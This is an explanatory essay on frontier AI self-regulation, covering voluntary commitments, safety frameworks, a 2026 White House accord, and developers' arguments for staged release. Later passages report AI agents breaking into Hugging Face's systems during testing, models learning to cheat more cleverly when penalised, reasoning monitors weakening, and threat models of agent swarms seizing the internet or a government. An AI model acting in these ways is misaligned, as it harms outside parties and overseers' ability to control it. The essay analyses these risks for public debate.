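# Deployment of AI without regulation: developers' risk warnings and their release practices

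## What developers warn of and what they have promised

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, and several of them say publicly that such systems could cause a catastrophe. They still release the systems, under rules that they mostly write, interpret and enforce themselves. This is called self-regulation, and the debate about it centres on OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

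On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on the company's own scale of danger. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and turn them into attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began the rollout two days later. Selected organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. It concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release, and it also supplied most of the published evidence.

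A reader who compares the two announcements may see recklessness or a company doing what it had promised. Deciding between these readings requires knowing what the developers had warned of and, separately, what they had promised.

### The warnings

The two best-known warnings date from May 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush record of the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was, suggesting that it might be unemployment, and Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said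 it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

Altman said that governments would have to intervene as models grew more powerful, and that the United States might require licences and tests for developing and releasing any model above a certain level of capability. When Senator Lindsey Graham suggested an agency that could grant and revoke licences, Altman agreed. He did not ask for a halt, and he told the same hearing that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released so far "vastly outweigh the risks". Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Marcus wanted a safety review, similar to drug approval, before any wide release, and objected that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to asking for trust.

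Later that month the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the launch, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of three leading developers: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, and two co-founders of xAI. The Center kept the list open after the launch, so some people on it may have signed after May 2023.

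The launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, lists executives of Microsoft and Google among the signatories and describes Meta's as notably missing. The common criticism that AI leaders warn of extinction but build the technology anyway therefore fits Meta's leadership less well than Altman, Hassabis or Amodei.

The sentence ranks priorities but gives no date, probability or course of action. Signing it did not commit anyone to slow down or withhold a model.

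### The promises

Companies made promises of that kind separately, as public voluntary commitments that no law required. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the first large set, eight commitments published by the White House in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

Two of the eight commitments concern safety. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to test in particular whether a model can help with biological weapons, hack or copy itself. They would also work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. Two more commitments concern security. The companies would protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who steals them can run)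 and reward outsiders who report flaws. The remaining four concern trust. The companies would give users a way to recognise AI-made sound and images, publish reports on the capabilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models, prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The eight commitments concern testing and disclosure, but they do not specify what a company must do when a test comes out badly. A developer could find that its model gave real help towards a weapon, report this in careful terms, and release the model without breaking any of them. Doing so would go against their spirit, since the White House's preamble includes a duty to make sure that products are safe before the public gets them, but the preamble is not one of the numbered commitments.

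The commitments were also narrower than they look. Those that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every later flagship model, but if it means the day of each release, they never apply to a company that trails the leader. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records that when eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model of the company making the promise. The commitments would then also apply to companies behind the leader. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, and xAI is not on the list.

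The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, addressing the point that the White House list had left open. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the signatories. According to AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain in advance what they would do if a model reached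 one. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. Each company was to publish a safety framework with the details by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

The promise to stop is the strongest commitment in these documents, but the company itself sets the risk threshold, with input from governments and other "trusted actors" as appropriate, and judges whether the remaining risk falls below it. Its approach "may evolve" if it announces the change and gives reasons, and it may withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the public benefit. OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed this room for revision because the field is changing quickly, a fair point given how few of its scientific methods are settled. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to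 halt, but said in the same release that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Still, a published threshold gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, which most developers had not provided in 2023.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. The policies differ a good deal in detail, but most follow roughly the same steps of reasoning, and each step requires someone inside the company to make a judgement.

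Each company first lists the ways a model could lead to severe harm, and the later steps cover only the threats on that list. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's list includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model acting on aims that its makers did not intend), whereas Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the analysis of each threat.

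For each threat, the company then sets a danger threshold, the level of capability at which it must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Anthropic's policy at the time (version 2.2) set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

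Words like "significantly" give developers latitude, but the choice of baseline gives them more and gets less attention. In its biological and chemical category, OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures against a world without generative AI. Meta's test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks it is concerned about. The 2021 baseline is fixed, but Meta's wording, on a plain reading, lets the bar rise as rivals release stronger models, because a capability that others already offer is no longer unique.

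To test Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological threats, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which compare what novices manage with and without the model. It also measured how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Such tests can easily understate a model's capability, since testers who prompt it clumsily will get less out of it than a determined attacker would. METR found a commitment to draw out a model's full capability in seven of the twelve frameworks, but not in xAI's. Outsiders may run some of the tests, usually before release and on terms the company sets.

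Developers rarely base a model's risk rating on test scores alone. xAI relies more than most on numerical benchmarks, which leaves less room for judgement, although its framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". At other developers, people weigh mixed evidence, and the rating depends a good deal on whether they favour the higher or lower one when that evidence is inconclusive. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It confirmed the rating more than three weeks later, after further benchmarks and trials by experts.

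Once a model crosses the threshold, the company must add safeguards. Some protect the weights from theft, because a thief could run the model without the developer's controls. Others limit what users can get out of the model. The company can train it to refuse certain requests, run separate programs that detect and block misuse, or give only selected users access to the most dangerous functions, which makes it a restricted release. At OpenAI, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. In both cases, OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, as its standard requires.

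The last step is deciding whether to release, restrict, delay or stop. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have both, while xAI has only conditions for halting deployment. All twelve companies describe some form of internal or external oversight and provide for revising their policies. A company that reaches an inconvenient threshold in its own policy can therefore apply the threshold, interpret it, or change it with public notice.

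Binding law is recent and incomplete. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act sets out similar steps.

### Three different gaps

Critics of the companies tend to run three complaints together, and the evidence for one of them often does nothing for the others.

The developers' promises may fall short of their warnings. Those who rank the risk from AI with that of nuclear war have promised mostly to test, report and add safeguards, and to halt only if those safeguards fail by the company's own measure. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating requires stronger protection but does not forbid release, so the rollout of Astra two days later was not on its face a breach. Anyone alarmed by the release is objecting either to the framework or to OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards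 were sufficient. No Meta executives had signed the extinction statement at its launch, but the company signed the Seoul commitments a year later.

A company can break a promise only if the promise is specific enough. A deadline for publishing a framework is, but the White House signatories' commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams" barely is. The text of the eight White House commitments gave no criteria for deciding when a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues had to turn them into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company.

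Outsiders may be unable to confirm that a company has kept even a definite promise. Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had published, and they acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reports, the companies had never promised to publish it. A zero for protecting model weights could therefore mean either that a company leaves its weights exposed or that it guards them well without disclosing how, perhaps for good security reasons. High scores have a related weakness because they rest on the company's own documents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) summarises the work of the independent experts behind the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence. According to the update, companies' implementation of their frameworks can be mixed, and outsiders have difficulty verifying it. The Seoul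 text does little to solve this problem. Signatories undertook to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing whether a company follows its own framework, so a company can meet that undertaking by explaining that they do not.

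## The case that voluntary commitments are enough

Opponents of new legislation argue that weak promises and poor verification do not show that a law would do better. Legislators can also write vague rules, and a bad statute is harder to revise than a bad company policy. Federal policy in the United States largely followed this view in 2026. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described an administration that relied on developers' voluntary cooperation, imposed no mandatory safety requirements, and cared more about cybersecurity and national security than about AI safety in general.

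Some opponents of regulation think self-regulation is sufficient. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to a report carried by Alaska Native News. MercoPress's *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports that he rejected any pre-emptive regulation when he was at the United Nations that month. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, has called for voluntary commitments, while other members of Congress have proposed mandatory safeguards.

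Others think only that legislation would be premature. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* accepts that AI needs regulating but would have the companies work out how. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes voluntary commitments as a "building block" for regulating the industry. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, has proposed that government authorise private bodies to certify developers who choose to join. Those developers would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. The scheme would need a statute, so Ball is not arguing that voluntary commitments alone are enough.

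Proof that companies routinely break their promises would refute the claim that self-regulation is sufficient, but it would do much less to weaken the argument that Congress does not yet know what rules to write.

### The White House accord

The founding document of the administration's approach is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and representatives of Microsoft attended the gathering, but neither company signed. Both had joined the White House commitments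 of 2023.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. It sets out four layers of control:

- Internal controls: the company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and requires controls to stop models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
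- An internal team: staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator: an independent party assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
- A board committee: independent directors oversee the work, receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

The auditor checks whether a company's controls operate as intended, not whether they are strong enough or whether a model is safe to release. None of the four layers specifies a test result that would oblige a company to hold a model back, whereas the Seoul commitments of 2024 at least required companies to define one themselves.

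The accord also has no enforcement mechanism. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord contains no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, and creates no government certification. Asked whether it bound the companies, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding." Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, answered on social media, "Self-regulation? That's a recipe for disaster." Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could "define what counts as safety". The signers did allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The accord's text is therefore closer to the view that legislation is premature than to Trump's own remarks.

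The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. She describes a developer that hires a firm that helped design the controls under review, agrees a narrow scope with it and receives a favourable report. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the omission is plain from the accord's text.

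Cato's main complaint is that the accord lists the companies' duties but doesn't define the government's powers. It leaves unclear who decides whether controls are "robust", whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action, and what sanctions the government may use. In May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, after Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns. The order Trump signed on 2 June was milder. It asked companies to give the government early access to models and cut the voluntary review period from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Cato also cites export controls on Anthropic's models as an example of a de facto market ban. It fears that officials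 will punish companies at their own discretion, whereas Warren fears that the government will do too little under the accord.

The main public step since the signing has been a timetable. On 3 December, officials met representatives of all six signatories. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. The deadlines give outsiders something definite to check, which the accord did not. But part of what they require is not new, since Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, had already committed to independent evaluators before the signing (Eastland,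 *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, 2026).

### What developers know

The most common argument for leaving safety to the developers is that they know how their models work and fail, while legislators mostly do not. The technology also changes faster than Congress can pass or amend a law. Detailed rules are therefore likely to target the wrong risks, or to require safeguards that are obsolete by the time they take effect. City Journal takes this argument furthest, claiming that nobody in government can or should try to work out how to regulate AI.

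Cato's more careful version accepts checks before harm occurs, because they can reveal a faulty process in time, but objects to rules that prescribe too much. Under the accord, a company must show that its process for reducing risk is sound, and a technically skilled auditor examines the claim. The company can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one, so testing methods can change as the models do.

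All this is an argument against a law that prescribes technical safeguards in detail, but a much weaker one against a law that requires a company to have safeguards, publish them and let an independent party check them. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, leaves the content of the framework it requires largely to the developer. A company may also understand a danger better than any official and still have a large financial interest in rating it low.

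Defenders can reply that the auditor's role is to counter that interest, and that even a short statute tends to grow. Agencies issue guidance, courts interpret it, and companies end up documenting whatever the regulator likes to see. That is a real drawback. But the auditor can counter that interest only if it is independent, and the accord doesn't define independence. The signatories could adopt Desai's remedies without a new law by agreeing on minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and clear statements of what an audit left out. Whether they do so is therefore a fair test of the knowledge argument.

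Not everyone who favours voluntary commitments trusts the auditors. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments of AI as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland. If he is right, the accord's third layer is worth little, and the public has to rely on the companies' own judgement and on any consequences they face for their mistakes.

### Who can afford the rules

Sacks is better known for arguing that large companies may welcome regulation because it hurts their smaller rivals more. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, since a company needs lawyers, documentation and audits whether it has fifty customers or fifty million. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.02% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million spends 20%. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation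 to benefit itself in this way.

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. On this view, developers warn of catastrophe to get rules that only the richest of them can afford. Amodei replied the same month that Anthropic had supported Senate Bill 53, whose main requirements do not apply to companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

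An exemption of that kind answers much of the cost argument, but a growing company eventually reaches the limit, and legislators can lower it later. The charge about motive is harder to settle but matters less. Anthropic could profit from a rule that also reduces a real risk, just as a seat belt maker could profit from a law requiring seat belts, so its interest is a reason to examine its evidence closely, not to reject it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei again urged the federal government to impose safety rules on all frontier developers. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

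The argument from capture also applies to the accord. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly and "establish standards and best practices", so six large companies are writing standards for an industry that includes many smaller ones. Cato concedes that courts may come to treat the accord as the industry's accepted practice and judge other developers by it, even though those developers had no say in it. Desai adds that expensive audits could shut small firms out. A supporter can answer that a newcomer may ignore a voluntary standard until a court decides otherwise, whereas it must obey a statute from the first day. That freedom helps newcomers but leaves a gap in the protection, because a new developer with a dangerous model could decline to sign, and Cato sees no clear consequence if it did.

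### The race with China

The administration treats American dominance in AI as a matter of national security, which gives it another reason to avoid binding rules. American law would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. If AI brings large military and economic advantages, a country that regulates alone could lose them to a rival that does not, and the world would have the same dangerous technology with less American influence over it. Someone who takes the risks seriously can accept this argument if they trust American developers more than Chinese ones. At the signing, Amodei spoke of both "very real risks" and the need to "win safely".

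The strength of the argument depends on how much a given rule would slow developers down. A developer might lose its lead if it had to wait a year for a licence. But the six signatories have already agreed to pay for an audit, so they evidently do not expect one to lose them the race, and it is hard to see why the same audit would do so if the law required it. Defenders would say that a legal duty causes delay through disputes over its meaning, lawsuits, and caution on the part of company lawyers. That may be true of a badly drafted law, but it has to be shown for each proposal.

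The argument about competition with China, taken at full strength, also counts against the companies' own promises to halt. If losing six months to a regulator would be dangerous, so would losing six months to a voluntary pause. Defenders of self-regulation can reply that a company may end its pause as soon as a rival catches up, while a statute stays in force. But then the pause protects the public only while the company is comfortably ahead.

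The argument also does not apply to an agreement that binds both sides, because it concerns rules that one country adopts alone. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called at the United Nations for "a single set of global principles and standards", which would meet the objection if China accepted them and others could check that it complied. Both conditions are demanding, but Trump's refusal went beyond doubts about them, because he opposed pre-emptive rules in principle.

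### Lawsuits, customers and reputation

Those who think self-regulation is sufficient argue that existing pressures give companies reason to behave well without a regulator. A company whose model causes harm may face lawsuits, lose customers and find it harder to hire. Cato adds that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could act against a company that breaks a public promise. Records from the audits would also let a court distinguish recklessness from an accident that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

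Supporters can also point to OpenAI, which cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns the day before the accord, according to the BBC as reported by MercoPress. No federal law required it to. Critics can cite OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta later disclosed further incidents. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by choosing another supplier, and customers have much less reason to punish a company for harming strangers than for selling them a product that fails.

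Lawsuits do protect strangers, but a company cannot pay out more than its assets, which is a serious limitation for catastrophic risk. If an accident would cause harm *H* and the company's assets are worth *A*, the most it can lose is the smaller of the two. If the accident has probability *p*, the company's expected liability is *p* × min(*H*, *A*), while the expected harm to society is *p* × *H*. A company worth $500 billion that risks a $2 trillion accident therefore bears at most a quarter of the harm, and it will tend to spend too little on prevention. In the extreme case that the 2023 extinction statement describes, the company would face no liability because no courts would remain.

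Defenders can answer that large disasters rarely come without smaller ones first, and that lawsuits, insurers and bad publicity would force improvements early. This is plausible for misuse and ordinary accidents, but less so for a first failure that is already very large, the kind the companies' own warnings describe.

City Journal relies on a different pressure, the threat of legislation. It quotes Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, who writes that companies adopt voluntary governance "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". Voters supply some of that threat. Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten respondents preferred candidates who back stricter limits on AI. But if companies regulate themselves because they fear a law, a president who rules one out weakens the self-regulation he is defending. On this argument,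 self-regulation works best when Congress has a bill ready and companies believe it might pass.

### What this view predicts

If voluntary commitments are enough, companies should keep definite promises even when doing so means losing money or a lead over rivals, since a promise kept only when it is convenient protects nobody. They will and should sometimes revise their frameworks, but the revisions should follow from better evidence about risk, and about as many should tighten a safeguard as loosen one. When a model crosses a danger threshold, its developer should delay or restrict it until the safeguards are ready, even if a competitor is about to release something similar.

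The accord allows an earlier test of whether voluntary commitments are enough. If they are, all six signatories should have an auditor, an internal team and minimum standards by the end of January 2027. Over the following year, at least some auditors should report findings that embarrass the companies paying them, because uniformly clean reports on technology this new would suggest that the audits were too narrow. Developers outside the accord should begin to adopt its practices, and companies that have serious incidents should lose business or change how they work.

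People who think legislation is merely premature need not expect every promise to hold. But they should expect the voluntary period to produce what a good law would require, such as tested audit methods, incident records and some agreement on standards, and they should be able to say at what point they would support legislation. The Super Intelligence Force, a body of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If people who call legislation premature still say so after that report and the first audits arrive, without saying what is missing, their position will be hard to distinguish from Trump's.

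## The developers' case for releasing what they warn about

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both warn that people could lose control of AI, and neither claims that companies can prevent this on their own. Their companies release powerful models anyway. OpenAI argues that society adapts best to AI when companies release it in stages. Anthropic argues that a careful company at the front of the industry can lead its rivals to adopt safer practices, and Amodei wants the law to deal with those that don't.

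### Gradual release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. It had trained the model in four sizes and published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it was concerned that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model on 5 November.

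In the meantime OpenAI and outside researchers studied what the versions could do, and Irene Solaiman and colleagues reported the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI found people discussing misuse online but no strong evidence of actual misuse. It then released the full model, partly because the last increase in size had added little credibility.

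The delay produced useful knowledge, but others had the technology after only about six months. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

OpenAI later made staged release its general policy and called it iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman argued that a gradual transition to AGI, which he defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans, gives people and institutions time to see what is happening, adapt the economy and pass regulation. Real use also shows a developer faults that its own tests miss. If a company kept its models secret until they were very powerful, society would have to adjust suddenly and without practice. Altman accepted that the balance of benefit and harm could shift, and said OpenAI would then change its plans significantly.

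In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI connected this optimism to a forecast that AI will develop like the printing press and the internet, at a pace that gives society a chance to adapt. It wanted AI about as capable as today's to "diffuse everywhere" with few new rules, and treated superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a separate case.

OpenAI and Miles Brundage, a former employee who worked on the release of GPT-2, disagree about the lesson of that release. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI described its caution over the model as a product of the time when it expected AGI to arrive in a single jump. Brundage replied that the release had been entirely consistent with iterative deployment. Their disagreement is about the burden of proof. In 2019 OpenAI held the full model back until it had looked for harm and found little. If that caution was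 excessive, a developer may release first and hold back only once the danger is clear.

The doctrine works only if society can recover from each release before the next one arrives. Someone has to notice the harm and be able to stop it, and the damage has to be small enough to repair. GPT-2 met this condition because it was weak. OpenAI could not have recalled the model once people had downloaded the weights, but the worst plausible result was a flood of bad text. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it, but a 2026 model may do far more damage than GPT-2 could before anyone notices. A company that publishes the weights of a very capable model takes on the same risk and cannot withdraw the model.

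If each release carried an independent 1% chance of a failure from which society could not recover, the chance of avoiding such a failure would be 0.99ⁿ after *n* releases, or about 82% after twenty and 61% after fifty. The 1% is only an illustration, but because risk accumulates across releases, gradual release works only if the lessons from each step lower the risk of the next one faster than growing capability raises it.

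The events of 2026 make this harder to assume. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a more cautious release schedule would not have prevented the attack. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, if equally misaligned, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, went further in lectures in November. According to Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He also sees a risk that a swarm of AI agents will try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.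 These are personal estimates, but if either man is roughly right, the doctrine's main condition may soon fail.

Christiano also questions how much developers learn from smaller failures, because a model penalised for cheating sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. Researchers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Altman said it would be "very bad" if companies and the world treated the next four years as they had the last four.

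Supporters of gradual release can answer that the Hugging Face attack was the kind of limited failure the industry is supposed to learn from, and that secrecy would leave the public with less warning. These are good arguments for small steps and disclosure, but they don't establish how long a company should wait between steps. In 2019 OpenAI took nearly nine months to release a single model. In 2026 it began the rollout of GPT-6 Astra in September and had released Astra 6.2 by late November, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*. That left less than three months to find out what the earlier model does in the world.

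### The race to the top

Gradual release explains why a company might publish a model it has built, but not why someone who fears a catastrophe would build it. Amodei's answer is what he calls the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how developers build and test their models, so a careful company can lower it for the whole industry.

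Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its risk reports help the public oversee the industry. But Amodei explains most fully how Anthropic influences other companies through recruitment. When a candidate takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes exert the same pressure. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because nobody has to coordinate it.

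Amodei's account is based on his own experience of hiring, but public events are consistent with it. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed the next May. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI then did the same. The other companies may have been imitating Anthropic, but they may also have been responding to METR, which had been promoting such frameworks to the whole industry, or to governments, which took them up at the Seoul summit.

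The race to the top is also likely to spread risk reports and the use of evaluators more easily than restraint. A rival can publish a risk report at little cost and win back some recruits. If it copies a decision to hold back a finished model for months, it loses revenue, and if it doesn't, it may win the cautious company's customers.

Amodei concedes a larger drawback. The strategy works better for the leading company, he says, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A company that wants to stay ahead has to keep building stronger models, and each one gives its rivals a new target. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over as head of Google DeepMind in August, described being at the frontier as "priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

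Anthropic therefore has to remove more risk through its example than it adds through speed. Amodei thinks its track record validates the strategy, and says the company has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. It is hard to check whether the strategy has worked, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. The pressure on the company is also growing. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

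Mowshowitz accepts that the recruitment effect exists but doesn't think it justifies the strategy. In his newsletter, thezvi, he writes that Anthropic's "top" is "woefully inadequate". If every company met Anthropic's standard but that standard was too low to prevent a catastrophe, the race to the top would have succeeded and the catastrophe would still happen, probably sooner because of the race in capability. Mowshowitz adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei admits in a footnote. Mowshowitz has a smaller worry that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise X without caring much about it, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits want.

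Amodei and Mowshowitz mostly agree about present systems, for which Mowshowitz thinks safeguards solve most of the problems in practice. They disagree about much more capable systems. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes the risks can be made so small, or of how Anthropic would discover in time that it was wrong. It is reasonable to expect Amodei to explain this, since Anthropic is building the systems.

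### The request for law

A good example does not restrain a company that ignores it, and Amodei does not claim that it does. He writes in the November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which Mowshowitz quotes with approval. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because one company that failed to comply could endanger the public.

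Until June 2026, Anthropic mostly supported laws that required transparency, arguing that the risks were not yet clear enough for precise rules. That month, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, whose effect on cybersecurity had convinced him that frontier models posed real risks to finance, infrastructure and national security.

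In September he added that developers must slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement, which could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which he thought every frontier company should treat as its own failure. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an understanding with China and other authoritarian states.

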